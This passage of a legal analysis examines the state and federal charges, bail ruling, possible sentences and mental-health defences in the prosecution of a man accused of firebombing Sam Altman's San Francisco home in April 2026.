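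Fire can create a kill zone. A person who pours fuel around a house and lights every exit leaves little doubt that he intends to kill everyone inside. One Molotov cocktail that burns the top of a gate is much weaker evidence of that intent. Jurors could reasonably infer that Moreno-Gama hoped to kill Altman and never thought about anyone else, or that he accepted a risk to others without intending to kill them, and either inference would rule out the kill zone theory.

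The guard's position when the device landed also matters. If guards put out the fire, as DW reported, they were near the gate afterward, but they could have been elsewhere when it landed. A guard inside the house, whether asleep or on duty, would fit the prosecution's theory better than one watching from the house next door.

This count is considerably weaker than the one for Altman. Prosecutors would probably do better to argue that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill anyone he found there than to rely on the kill zone theory, because *Stone* doesn't require them to show that he tried to kill everyone around Altman. They may also have stronger evidence in the unpublished parts of the document.

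### Two ways to a life sentence

Section 18745 punishes anyone who explodes or ignites a destructive device "with intent to commit murder". The attempted murder counts also require intent to kill, so jurors who doubt that Moreno-Gama meant to kill anybody should acquit him of all three counts.

The charge still helps prosecutors because the section doesn't require a named victim, so they can argue simply that he meant to murder someone at the house. A conviction also carries an automatic sentence of life with the possibility of parole, whereas attempted murder carries at most nine years unless it was premeditated. He could therefore face a life sentence even if jurors decided that he formed an intent to kill only at the last moment.

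Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 601. Attempted Murder* (2025), jurors consider premeditation separately, and only after they have convicted the defendant of attempted murder. They decide whether he weighed the considerations for and against killing and decided to kill before he acted. He can make that decision quickly. In this case, a conviction on the Altman count would probably lead quite easily to a finding of premeditation, because the document that shows an intent to kill also shows that Moreno-Gama had thought about it beforehand.

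It's slightly unclear whether prosecutors have formally alleged premeditation, which they must do before a judge can impose a life sentence for attempted murder. The district attorney's announcement lists the allegation about the incendiary device but not one of premeditation, but ABC News reported that Jenkins had charged Moreno-Gama over an alleged "premeditated plot".

Jenkins said that the state charges carry 19 years to life, the Associated Press reported. She hasn't published her arithmetic, but one plausible version goes like this:

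1. A prisoner serving life with the possibility of parole must normally serve at least seven years before release. With two alleged victims, a judge can order two such sentences to run one after the other, which makes 14 years.
2. California usually adds a year when a defendant personally uses a dangerous weapon. Two counts would add two years, for a total of 16.
3. The longest term for attempted arson at the headquarters is three years, which brings the total to 19.

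Other combinations also add up to 19 years, so she may have used a different one. Under any of them, he would have to serve 19 years before he could seek parole if convicted of the most serious charges. He could receive far less if jurors convicted him only of the other charges, so 19 years isn't the minimum for the whole case, though the common phrase "ranging from 19 years to life" makes it sound like one.

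A judge also cannot add up all eleven sentences. California generally forbids punishing someone more than once for a single act, and most of the charges over the attack on the house concern a single throw of one device. There is an exception for violence against several victims, so the count involving the guard could add years to the sentence even though the guard was unhurt.

### The claim of overcharging

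Ward, Moreno-Gama's public defender, called the case "a property crime, at best" after the first state hearing in April. She said no one got hurt and prosecutors were "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder, life exposure case" to win a billionaire's support and score political points. She also accused them of exploiting a vulnerable young man's mental illness.

The defense had also objected in court to the prosecution's language. During an argument over the wording of a protective order, Trevisan said that Moreno-Gama had "tried to murder someone, throw a bomb and set fire to a building". The defense called this a misstatement of the case, according to the Davis Vanguard's *SF Public Defenders Say Attempted Murder Case in Alleged Attack*. At the bail hearing in May, Ward's colleague Abusamra asked whether prosecutors would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were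 "a normal member of the public".

Jenkins answered that the evidence shows an intent to murder. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". According to Bloomberg Government, she said her office would charge anyone who came to San Francisco to commit murder and tried to do it, whether the victim was a billionaire or an "average San Franciscan". Trevisan told the judge in May that the accusation of favoritism was "offensive and untrue", and that few people build Molotov cocktails and throw them at homes.

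The point about injuries is mostly a legal one, and the prosecution has the stronger argument because attempted murder doesn't require an injury. A man who fires at someone and misses has committed the same crime as one who wounds his victim. The lack of injuries could still matter at sentencing, and the small fire gives jurors some reason to doubt that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill.

Whether the attack was a property crime depends on the evidence of Moreno-Gama's intent. If the document means what it seems to mean, Ward's description is wrong. The description is more accurate if jurors doubt that he meant to kill anyone, though "vandalism" would still understate throwing a firebomb at a house at night.

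The complaint about Altman's wealth concerns fairness, and it could be justified even if Moreno-Gama is guilty. Prosecutors choose which charges to file, and a charge that carries a life sentence puts heavy pressure on a defendant to accept a plea deal, even if a jury might reject the charge. The best test would be to compare this case with others in which the same office charged people who threw firebombs at the homes of ordinary residents. Neither side cited any such cases in the published accounts of the hearings. Trevisan replied that such attacks are rare, which may be correct but doesn't answer Abusamra's question.

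Some of the charging decisions suggest that Jenkins's office didn't always choose the heaviest charge available. It charged the burning of the gate as arson of ordinary property, the lowest grade, and the threat at the headquarters only as an attempt. It didn't charge attempted murder at the headquarters, although guards reported a threat to kill people there. The guard's count, however, is the best example for the defense, because it adds a possible life sentence on much thinner public evidence.

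Even strong evidence of favoritism might not get the charges dismissed. A California defendant who claims discriminatory prosecution has to show that officials deliberately singled him out for an improper reason and wouldn't otherwise have prosecuted him. Moreno-Gama's lawyers would struggle to show that the district attorney would have declined to prosecute a firebombing if the victim were poor, since their complaint is about which charges she chose.

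### If prosecutors can't prove an intent to kill

Jurors who reject attempted murder can't convict Moreno-Gama of attempted voluntary manslaughter instead. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 603. Attempted Voluntary Manslaughter* (2025) also requires an intent to kill, and it reduces attempted murder to this lesser crime only when the defendant acted in a sudden quarrel or the heat of passion. Moreno-Gama's weeklong trip from Texas doesn't suggest either.

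California also reduces attempted murder to attempted manslaughter when a person honestly but unreasonably believes that he must kill to prevent an immediate death. Moreno-Gama's lawyers might consider this argument because he believed that AI would very probably wipe out humanity, but it would almost certainly fail. The California Supreme Court said in *In re Christian S.* (1994) that fear of future harm isn't enough, however great the fear and however likely the harm.

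The most serious remaining charge would be possession of a destructive device with intent to injure. That charge, under section 18740, also covers intent to frighten people or destroy property. A person who throws a lit Molotov cocktail at a house almost always intends at least one of these results, so the charge would be hard to defeat if prosecutors prove that Moreno-Gama threw it. His lawyers could dispute whether the Molotov cocktail meets California's definition of a destructive device, which depends partly on the fuel, and prosecutors may need a laboratory report to show that it does.

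The charges of arson, attempted arson and possession would also stand, as would all three charges for the headquarters. If jurors convicted him of every charge that doesn't require an intent to kill, the longest likely sentence would be about eight years. Seven of those years would come from section 18740, and the attempted arson and attempted threats at the headquarters would add about one more, because California usually imposes only a third of the middle term for each additional crime.

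Jurors could also split their verdict, finding that he meant to kill Altman but acquitting him of trying to kill the guard. He would then avoid only the years that the second count adds. He would still face life in prison, either for a premeditated attempt to kill Altman or for igniting the device with intent to murder.

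## Detention without bail and the course of the hearings

The attempted murder charges allowed Judge Wine to deny Moreno-Gama bail on May 12. California's constitution gives most defendants a right to bail but lets a judge refuse it to someone accused of a violent felony. By then a federal magistrate judge had also ordered him into custody. News coverage of the state and federal cases runs only to July 8.

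| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 | State | Judge Wine postpones the arraignment and orders Moreno-Gama held without bail |
| May 1 | Federal | Magistrate Judge Hixson sends him into the custody of the U.S. Marshals Service |
| May 5 | State | He pleads not guilty to all charges |
| May 12 | State | Judge Wine refuses bail after hearing both sides |
| May 12 | Federal | Date set for a preliminary hearing; no reported outcome |
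| May 15 | State | Date first set for the preliminary hearing, which moves to August at his request |
| July 8 | State | A judge sets the preliminary hearing for August 19 |
| August 19 | State | Date set for the preliminary hearing; no reported outcome |

### From the first appearance to the pleas

Before the first state hearing, the San Francisco District Attorney said her office would ask the court to hold Moreno-Gama without bail because of the risk to the public. Prosecutors made that argument on April 14 and the judge agreed, KTVU reported. The hearing was brief, and the defense seems to have waited until May to make its full argument for release.

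Federal prosecutors had filed their complaint the day before, but Moreno-Gama didn't appear in federal court for another two and a half weeks because San Francisco authorities were already holding him. At his hearing before Magistrate Judge Hixson on May 1, he spoke only to give his name and age and to confirm that he understood the charges, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors asked for detention, arguing that he was dangerous and might flee. His federal defender, Linker, didn't ask for his release.

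Moreno-Gama returned to state court on Tuesday, May 5. He stayed silent while Ward entered his not guilty pleas, the Associated Press reported. The judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation. The pleas reveal little about his defense, and he can still change them if the two sides reach a deal.

### When California can refuse bail

Article I, section 12 of the state constitution says that a defendant "shall be released on bail" unless an exception applies. Apart from capital crimes, there are two exceptions. The one that best fits this case covers felonies involving violence or sexual assault against another person. A judge who relies on it has to find both of the following:

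- The facts are "evident or the presumption great", which means that the evidence of guilt is strong.
- There is clear and convincing evidence of a "substantial likelihood" that the defendant's release would result in great bodily harm to others.

The other exception covers any felony if the defendant has threatened someone with great bodily harm and there is a substantial likelihood that he would carry out the threat. The judge again needs clear and convincing evidence, which must make a claim highly probable. This standard is higher than the "more likely than not" standard of most civil cases but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

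The California Supreme Court explained the first finding in *In re White* (2020). The judge asks whether the prosecution has enough solid evidence for a reasonable jury to convict, without deciding whether a jury would. The court also said that a "substantial likelihood" of harm must be more than a possibility.

A year later, the court added a requirement in *In re Humphrey* (2021), which also came from San Francisco. Police had arrested Kenneth Humphrey for following an elderly man into his apartment and taking $7 and a bottle of cologne. A judge set bail at $600,000 and later reduced it to $350,000, but Humphrey couldn't pay either amount. The Supreme Court held that a judge can't keep a defendant in jail just because he is too poor to pay. A judge can detain someone to protect the public only if there is clear and convincing evidence that no less restrictive condition would reasonably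 do so. The court gave electronic monitoring, regular check-ins, supervised housing and treatment as examples of such conditions. The judge must also put the reasons for detention on the record.

Section 28 of the constitution makes the safety of the public and the victim the "primary considerations" in bail decisions. *Humphrey* left open how sections 12 and 28 fit together when a charge falls outside the exceptions. That question shouldn't matter much in Moreno-Gama's case while he faces attempted murder charges, which fall within the exception for violent felonies.

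### The bail hearing

The bail hearing must have taken place on May 12. Courthouse News reported only that it was on a Tuesday, and May 12 was the only Tuesday between the May 5 pleas and a hearing due on May 15.

Ward asked Judge Wine to release Moreno-Gama on his own recognizance (a promise to return to court) or set bail at $10,000. A bail bond company usually charges around a tenth of the bail, so his family might have secured his release for about $1,000, even though he faced a possible life sentence.

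The defense argued that Moreno-Gama was neither dangerous nor likely to flee, citing his mother's move to support him and backing from churches. A relative nearby could make him more likely to come to court, and could call the police or a doctor if he got worse. The defense also asked the judge to consider that nobody had been hurt.

The published account doesn't mention Ward offering an ankle monitor, a curfew or a place in a treatment program. If she didn't, that was a weakness in the request, because in California a defendant forfeits bail for failing to appear in court, not for committing another crime. A $10,000 bond would therefore have given Moreno-Gama a reason to return to court but done almost nothing to prevent another attack.

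Trevisan opposed bail at any amount and called Moreno-Gama "extraordinarily dangerous". She argued that whatever support he had from his family and community hadn't stopped him in April. This was probably her best answer to Ward, because Moreno-Gama had been living with his family before he traveled to California. The defense could reasonably reply that his mother now knew what to watch for and would supervise him under a court order, though she would have had to notice another trip in time, and the first had taken him 1,900 miles. Trevisan also complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward said she had handed over everything she intended to use.

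Judge Wine sided with the prosecution. He cited the violence toward Altman and the "lengthy" time spent planning it, and called it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but said that at a bail hearing he had to protect the public, and that "holding him here does that."

### Was detention necessary?

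The strength of the evidence was probably the easiest part of the constitutional test for prosecutors to meet. The document's statement about killing Altman gives a jury enough to convict Moreno-Gama of attempted murder if it believes the prosecution's account. That charge fits the exception for violence against another person, although defense lawyers could argue that a fire on a gate was violence against property. Prosecutors could also have relied on the exception for threats, because guards reported that he threatened to kill people at OpenAI's headquarters.

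The likelihood of future harm is harder to assess because it requires a prediction. Both reasons that Courthouse News attributed to the judge concern what Moreno-Gama had already done. Past conduct is usually the best evidence available, and here it is fairly strong. By the prosecution's account, he attacked a house, crossed the city and threatened to kill people at a second place within an hour and a half. He was also carrying names and addresses of other people in the industry. The attack therefore doesn't look like a quarrel with one person that a stay-away order could resolve.

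Moreno-Gama's lack of a reported criminal record favors release only weakly. Most people who have never been arrested don't go on to commit serious violence, but he is accused of having just firebombed a house. The defense's explanation that illness caused the attack also strengthened the case for detention. If it was right, he would be safe to release only once treatment had controlled the illness, and the hearing took place a month after the fire.

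Judge Wine's reported reasoning is weakest on the alternatives to jail. He said that holding Moreno-Gama protected the public, which is true of almost any dangerous defendant. The test in *Humphrey* is whether anything short of jail would also have protected the public well enough. Courthouse News doesn't report Wine discussing house arrest, monitoring or residential treatment. He may well have done so, since a short news story leaves out most of a hearing. The transcript would show whether he did.

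If he didn't consider those options, the defense could ask a higher court to review the detention order. The usual remedy is a new bail hearing rather than immediate release. Humphrey won a new hearing, and the judge then released him on conditions that included a residential treatment program.

A new hearing probably wouldn't have freed Moreno-Gama. An ankle monitor shows where someone is but can't stop him, and police might not reach an executive's home before he did. House arrest would have depended heavily on his mother, who had only just arrived in the city. The most serious alternative would have been a secure treatment program, but one would have had to accept a man charged with trying to kill two people. The decision to detain him was probably right, even if the reported explanation for it was incomplete.

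The defense can ask for bail again if circumstances change, as they could at the preliminary hearing. If the judge there dismissed the charges that require an intent to kill, most of the remaining charges would concern property or possession, and Ward could argue that the exception for violent felonies no longer applied. Prosecutors would then have to rely more on the alleged threats at the headquarters.

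### Custody in two systems

When two governments want to prosecute the same defendant, the one that arrests him first normally has priority for custody until it releases him, drops its charges or finishes punishing him. The other government can use a court order to take temporary custody of him for hearings and then return him. San Francisco police arrested Moreno-Gama, so California had priority.

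Hixson's order on May 1 put Moreno-Gama in the custody of the U.S. Marshals Service, yet four days later he was in state court in a jail uniform. The state had most likely lent him to the federal court and then taken him back. The federal order would then have served mainly as a hold, taking effect if California released him.

This greatly reduced what Ward could win on May 12. Even if Judge Wine had released Moreno-Gama or the family had paid the $10,000, the marshals would probably have picked him up from the jail. He would have gone home only if a federal judge had also agreed to release him.

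Linker told Hixson that she would normally seek release but wouldn't in this case because Moreno-Gama was already in detention, Courthouse News reported. Even if she had won his release in federal court, he would have remained in a San Francisco jail. She reserved the right to ask later, so she gave up little by waiting. After the hearing, she said she was "glad nobody was injured" and wanted a fair resolution for him.

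She would also have had a difficult argument to make. Under the federal Bail Reform Act, a judge normally decides whether any conditions of release would protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. But the law presumes that no conditions would be enough for certain crimes, including every offense on the federal terrorism list with a maximum sentence of at least ten years. Section 844(i), the arson charge in this case, is one of those offenses.

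Probable cause for the arson charge is enough to trigger the presumption of detention, without any finding that Moreno-Gama had a terrorist purpose. The defense can counter the presumption with evidence such as family ties or a treatment plan. The government still has to persuade the judge that he should be detained, but the judge continues to give the presumption some weight. Linker would have had more evidence to offer after a period of successful treatment than she did on May 1.

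Time in jail before trial usually counts toward a later sentence. But federal law doesn't count days already credited toward another sentence, so Moreno-Gama might not get credit for the same months in both cases. The effect would be small if a judge let the two sentences run at the same time, but could add months or years to his total time in prison if they ran one after the other.

### Which case is likely to go first

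By July, public reports showed the state case further along than the federal one. It had pleas, a bail ruling and a preliminary hearing date, while no federal hearing had been reported since May 1. California also had the first claim to Moreno-Gama, and its charges carry heavier sentences. The district attorney has another reason to want the state trial held first, because a federal verdict could give the defense grounds to seek dismissal of some state charges, as it did for David DePape.

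DePape's prosecution also shows that the case that advances first may not be the first to reach trial. San Francisco police arrested him in October 2022, and a state judge ordered him to stand trial that December, but the federal trial came first, in November 2023. The state trial followed in 2024. The same state and federal prosecutors' offices are now prosecuting Moreno-Gama.

The federal charges may also be quicker to try, because they don't require proof that he wanted to kill anyone. Federal law generally requires a trial within 70 days of the indictment or the first appearance in that court, whichever is later. California gives prosecutors 60 days from the arraignment that follows the preliminary hearing. These limits don't help much in predicting which case will be tried first, because defendants often agree to more time and courts don't count many kinds of delay.

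The state trial seems slightly more likely to come first, mainly because the federal case had seen so little activity. An active federal trial schedule would be a good reason to change that estimate. A plea deal covering both cases would avoid both trials, and the lawyers would have good reason to negotiate the cases together. Otherwise, Moreno-Gama could plead guilty in one court and still face trial in the other.

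### July 8 and after

Hixson set the federal preliminary hearing for May 12, the same day as the state bail hearing. Courthouse News didn't mention a federal hearing in its report that day. The lawyers may have postponed it, or a grand jury indictment may have made it unnecessary.

On July 8, the state judge set the preliminary hearing for August, later than California normally allows. The hearing must take place within 60 days of the plea, in this case by July 4, unless the defendant personally agrees to wait, as Moreno-Gama did. ABC7 San Francisco reported that the court also heard about his diagnosis and its possible effect on the case.

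By then he had been in custody for 89 days. Ward told reporters that he "needs care and not to be caged", and asked whether society would just jail people like him forever. The defense had asked for the latest delay, but a defendant can need more time to prepare and still be worse off for every week he spends in jail.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published reports on whether the preliminary hearing took place on August 19, whether any witness testified or whether a judge ordered Moreno-Gama to stand trial. There also appear to be no reports of a guilty plea, a trial date or his release.

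The hearing was most likely postponed again. It had already moved once, and reporters had covered even a short session in July to set a date. They would probably have covered testimony about an alleged attempt to kill Altman, and a guilty plea would have been bigger news still. However, reporters do miss hearings, and the San Francisco Superior Court's case file would show what happened.

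## Mental illness and what it can change in law

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say mental illness explains the attack. Their account has become more specific since April, but no published report shows that a court has tested it. If he was ill, the effect on the case depends on how and when the illness affected his thinking.

### How the defense account developed

After the first state hearing, on April 14, Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been having "an acute mental health crisis", Bloomberg Government reported. She also said he was autistic, according to PBS News' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026). His parents said shortly after the attack that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun having mental health problems.

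The evaluation that the judge ordered on May 5 was due to be discussed at a hearing later that month, Newsday reported. The results are not public.

At the bail hearing on May 12, Ward said Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News. In July she said he had been suffering from "acute psychosis" at the time of the attack and was now in treatment. ABC7 San Francisco reported that the court also heard he had a diagnosis that qualified him for mental health diversion, a California procedure that suspends a prosecution during treatment and can lead to dismissal of the charges.

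Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, severely disordered thinking, or delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. "Acute" means the symptoms are severe and usually recent. "Acute psychosis" doesn't identify a particular illness, since psychosis can come from schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression or drugs, among other causes. Ward has publicly named only one of the diagnoses, autism.

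Moreno-Gama's visits to a psychiatrist are the most useful part of this account. They began about two months before the attack, so his lawyers can't have arranged them for the case, and appointment records could confirm them. But the visits don't show what the psychiatrist found or what Moreno-Gama's mental state was on April 10. It also matters whether he was prescribed medication and took it.

Autism is a developmental condition rather than a psychotic illness, and there is little reason to think it makes people violent. It probably matters less to the legal questions than the alleged psychosis does, though it could affect how jurors interpret his manner or blunt writing.

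### The prosecution's answer

Jenkins, the district attorney, said there was no evidence that Moreno-Gama had mental health problems. Courthouse News reported that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be" and worked diligently to carry it out. She qualified this with "at this point in time", and her office may not have seen any medical records by then. Her description doesn't rule out psychosis, because a person with delusions can pursue a mission diligently.

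By the bail hearing, prosecutors had the mostly blacked-out doctor's report. Trevisan called the defense's refusal to provide more information "misleading". Ward replied that prosecutors weren't entitled to more until 30 days before trial.

Ward was probably right about her obligations. California generally requires the defense to disclose reports only from experts it intends to call at trial, at least 30 days before trial. But Trevisan had a reasonable point about fairness, because the defense was using Moreno-Gama's illness to argue for his release, and prosecutors can't properly challenge a diagnosis without reading the evidence for it.

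Judge Wine refused bail without resolving the dispute. According to published accounts of the hearings, no doctor testified. The diagnoses, the dates of treatment and the claim of psychosis on April 10 therefore still rest on statements by Moreno-Gama's lawyers, with some support from his parents.

### Is he competent to stand trial?

California law offers four main ways for mental illness to affect the case. Each has its own test:

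| Route | Question | Burden | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Can he understand the case and rationally help his lawyers now? | Whoever claims incompetence must show it is more likely than not | The case stops while he receives treatment |
| Diversion | Did a disorder contribute to the crime, and can he safely receive treatment in the community? | The defense supplies evidence of a disorder; the judge decides | Up to two years of treatment, then dismissal |
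| No intent to kill | Did he actually intend to kill? | Prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt | Acquittal of the charges that require that intent |
| Insanity | Did he understand what he was doing and that it was wrong? | He must show that insanity is more likely than not | Commitment for treatment instead of a prison sentence |

Competence concerns a defendant's mental state during the case, not at the time of the crime. If a judge doubts a defendant's competence, the criminal case normally stops while experts examine him. In June 2026, a court paused a murder case near San Diego for this reason, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Criminal proceedings paused in 'Trump House' murder case* (2026).

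A finding of incompetence delays the case. Doctors then have up to two years, in a felony case, to try to restore the defendant's competence, usually with medication. The prosecution resumes if they succeed. Otherwise, a civil court may order him to stay in a locked facility.

Serious mental illness doesn't always make a defendant incompetent to stand trial. A judge found the man accused of fatally stabbing the actor James Handy incompetent, according to CBS News' *Actor James Handy's alleged killer found mentally incompetent for prosecution*. But in September another judge found a woman accused of shooting at the singer Rihanna's home competent and restarted her case, according to MyNewsLA's *Judge Rules Woman Mentally Competent to Stand Trial in Rihanna Home Shooting* (2026).

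There is little public evidence that Moreno-Gama is incompetent to stand trial. He told a federal judge on May 1 that he understood the charges, and the state case continued after the May 5 order for an evaluation. If the judge had ordered it because he doubted Moreno-Gama's competence, the case would normally have stopped. Its purpose may instead have been to establish a diagnosis or plan treatment. He could still become incompetent if his condition gets worse.

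### What diversion requires

In the state case, diversion would help Moreno-Gama most, because it could end the case without a trial or conviction. Section 1001.36 of the Penal Code allows it for most crimes, including attempted murder and his other charges. The exclusions include murder, voluntary manslaughter and many sex crimes.

He would need a diagnosis of a mental disorder, and almost any recognized disorder would qualify. The disorder must also have been a significant factor in the crime. If a doctor diagnosed him within the relevant five-year period, the judge must accept that it was, unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the disorder played no part. A psychotic illness diagnosed in February or March would almost certainly meet this test. Prosecutors could object more easily if he was diagnosed only after his arrest.

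It is harder to convince a judge that he would be safe in the community. Since diversion began in 2018, the test has been whether a defendant would pose an "unreasonable risk of danger to public safety", according to The Mendocino Voice's *Gavin Newsom signs law limiting mental health diversion* (2026). According to a California Senate analysis, this means an unreasonable risk of committing a "super strike", a category of very serious crimes that includes murder and attempted murder. A judge who expected only lesser assaults couldn't refuse diversion on this ground.

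Governor Gavin Newsom signed a change to the test for diversion on June 29, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 46* (2026), the judge must find that the defendant won't pose "a substantial and undue risk to the physical safety of another person". The judge can consider the defendant's treatment plan, history of violence and current charge. The new text also makes clear that diversion is "discretionary in all cases". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bipartisan measure giving judges stronger tools* (2026) presented the change as a response to court decisions that had limited how judges could weigh public safety.

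The bill sets no effective date and passed as an ordinary bill rather than an urgency measure, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. Moreno-Gama's lawyers might argue that the older test still applies to a crime from April 2026. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Frahs* (2020) that the original diversion law applied to earlier crimes because it could reduce punishment. It is less clear whether a law that makes diversion harder to get also applies to earlier crimes.

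The choice of test may matter less for Moreno-Gama than for most defendants. He is accused of attempted murder, which is a "super strike", so a judge who feared he would repeat the alleged attack could refuse diversion under either test.

### Two attempted murder cases with opposite outcomes

Dharmesh Patel, a California radiologist, drove his Tesla off a 250-foot cliff in January 2023 with his wife and two young children inside. All four survived. He told a psychiatrist that he was depressed and had delusions that kidnappers would traffic the children.

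After a California father drove his family off a cliff, prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and opposed diversion to mental health treatment. They argued that his paranoia and delusions were symptoms of schizoaffective disorder, while the defense relied on a diagnosis of major depression. His wife testified that she didn't want him prosecuted. Judge Susan Jakubowski granted diversion, accepting the defense's diagnosis and noting that he had no history of violence, according to ABC News' *California dad who drove family off cliff will get mental health treatment*. He moved in with his parents, wore a GPS bracelet, surrendered his passport and driver's license, and reported to the court weekly.

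He completed two years of treatment, and on July 6, 2026 a judge dismissed every charge. Steve Wagstaffe, the county's district attorney, said the law required the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Charges against dad who drove family off cliff dropped* (2026). After a successful diversion, California also treats the arrest for most purposes as if it never happened.

By contrast, a Los Angeles judge granted Job Uriah Taylor diversion in March 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of attacking three people in Santa Monica within an hour in March 2023, permanently disabling one of them with a metal pipe. Taylor had struggled with his mental health since he was 12, according to the defense motion described in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Superior Court (Taylor)* (2026).

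The appeals court overturned that decision in September 2025, reheard the case, and reached the same result in March 2026. It emphasized that Taylor had repeatedly abandoned treatment and had left a psychiatric facility just before the attacks. It saw no evidence that he would follow a voluntary program. The California Supreme Court then declined to review the ruling (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, *State’s Highest Court Lets Stand Ruling That Los Angeles Judge Abused Discretion*, 2026). Because the appeals court published its opinion, lawyers can cite it in other California cases, including Moreno-Gama's.

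Moreno-Gama resembles Patel in some ways. He has no reported criminal record, his illness is said to be recent, and his mother has moved to support him. But Patel's delusions concerned his own children and his wife wanted him home, while Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked a stranger and carried the names and addresses of others. It slightly helps the defense that, as Cobo of the FBI said in April, investigators had not identified specific threats to the other AI leaders named in the document (KQED, 2026).

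His psychiatric treatment before the attack could help either side. If he was seeing a psychiatrist and taking medication, and attacked Altman's home anyway, a judge would have reason to doubt that similar treatment would keep people safe. If he had stopped taking his medication, prosecutors would compare him to Taylor. His best argument for diversion would be that doctors hadn't yet recognized how ill he was, and that a new treatment had worked well for many months in jail.

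On the public evidence, a judge would probably refuse diversion. It is still possible, especially if the judge at the preliminary hearing dismissed the attempted murder charges.

### Has the defense asked for diversion?

No published report describes a request for diversion. At the July 8 hearing, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a qualifying diagnosis, which meets only one of the requirements. According to ABC7 San Francisco, Ward told reporters afterward that the defense was not pursuing diversion at that time.

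Moreno-Gama can wait to request mental health diversion without losing the option. *Pretrial Request for Mental Health Diversion* (2024) explains that the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Braden* (2023) that a defendant can ask until the trial begins or he pleads guilty or no contest. His lawyers may first want a longer record of successful treatment, or want to see whether the most serious charges survive the preliminary hearing. They may also want to keep his medical records private for longer. But if they wait until after January 1, they would probably face the new safety test.

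The federal hold on Moreno-Gama may be another reason to wait, since it would keep him in jail even if a state judge approved treatment in the community. If he completed diversion and the state dismissed its charges, federal prosecutors could still pursue theirs. Diversion is therefore worth less to him than it was to Patel, unless his lawyers can settle both cases together.

### Could illness disprove an intent to kill?

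At trial, the defense could use evidence of mental illness to contest the three state charges that require an intent to kill. Section 28 of the Penal Code lets jurors consider such evidence when they decide whether a defendant "actually formed" the required intent, but it doesn't allow the defense to argue that he lacked the *capacity* to form it.

California used to allow that argument, known as diminished capacity. In 1979 a San Francisco jury convicted Dan White of manslaughter rather than murder for shooting Mayor George Moscone and Supervisor Harvey Milk, after psychiatrists testified that depression had left him unable to premeditate. The verdict caused riots, and the state soon abolished the defense. Today a psychiatrist could describe Moreno-Gama's symptoms and how they affect thinking, but couldn't tell jurors whether he intended to kill Altman.

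This route gives him the most favorable burden of proof. His lawyers only have to leave jurors with a reasonable doubt about whether he had the intent, without proving that he was ill or that he lacked it. But even if they succeeded, the arson, possession and headquarters charges would remain.

Psychosis often gives people a reason to kill rather than preventing them from intending to. A man who wrongly believes that God has told him to kill his neighbor still intends to kill him. If Moreno-Gama attacked Altman because of a delusion that he had to, the delusion would explain his intent without disproving it. It wouldn't reduce the crime to attempted manslaughter either, because the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Elmore* (2014) that a purely delusional belief in the need for self-defense must be raised through an insanity plea.

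His lawyers would need evidence that he was trying to do something other than kill Altman. For example, he might have believed that the fire was a symbolic test and that God would protect Altman, which would change the meaning of the letter's reference to "a sign from the divine". But the document contains a plain statement about killing Altman, and little in the published fragments supports the symbolic reading. Illness could more easily raise doubt about premeditation, though that alone wouldn't rule out a life sentence.

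### Can someone plan carefully while psychotic?

Cobo said the attack "was not spontaneous" the day before Ward first described a mental health crisis. They could both be right, because a delusion may distort one set of beliefs and leave ordinary skills mostly intact. People with delusions can book hotels, drive long distances and buy supplies. Prosecutors in Patel's case said he had been paranoid and delusional for weeks before the crash, yet he was well enough to take his family on a road trip.

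Planning is much harder to reconcile with severely disordered thinking. A person who can't follow a conversation is unlikely to travel 1,900 miles, find a particular house and reach a company's headquarters. The planning therefore weakens a claim that Moreno-Gama didn't know what he was doing, but it does little to show that his reasons were sane.

If he prepared "for weeks", as Trevisan alleges, the timing is harder for the defense to explain. The psychosis would need to have lasted for much of that time or led him to act on a plan he already had. Psychotic episodes can last for months, so the first is possible. The psychiatrist's notes from February and March would be the best evidence, because the psychiatrist wrote them before anyone had a reason to argue about a prosecution.

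Moreno-Gama's fear of AI doesn't show that he was delusional. Psychiatrists generally don't classify a belief as a delusion if it is common in a person's culture or subculture, and many researchers share some version of his fear. A convincing diagnosis would need symptoms beyond the belief, such as hearing voices or being convinced that he had a unique role in preventing extinction.

Experts can disagree sharply about whether an attacker with political motives is psychotic. Two psychiatrists diagnosed Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, with paranoid schizophrenia. Two others then concluded that he wasn't psychotic, and the court agreed. Jurors in Moreno-Gama's case could face a similar dispute.

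### The insanity defense

An insanity plea would let Moreno-Gama argue that he isn't criminally responsible even if he meant to kill. He has reportedly pleaded only not guilty, so he would have to add the plea. His lawyers can't enter it against his wishes, which could matter if he still thinks the attack was a rational response to AI.

The trial would then have two parts. Jurors would first decide whether he committed the crimes, and consider his sanity only if they convicted him. He would have to prove that, because of mental illness, he couldn't understand what he was doing or couldn't tell right from wrong.

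Moreno-Gama seems to have understood that he was throwing a firebomb, so an insanity defense would probably concern whether he understood that it was wrong. That argument succeeded in *People v. Skinner* (1985). Jesse Skinner strangled his wife under the delusion that the marriage vow "till death do us part" gave him a God-given right to kill her. He knew that he was killing her, but the California Supreme Court held that he was legally insane because he couldn't understand that it was wrong.

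In California, a defendant who knew his act was illegal may still qualify for the insanity defense if mental illness left him unable to see that it was morally wrong by society's standards. He doesn't qualify merely because he rejected those standards in favor of his own. Someone who thinks "most people would condemn this, but they don't understand the danger" is therefore sane under this test, however extreme his views.

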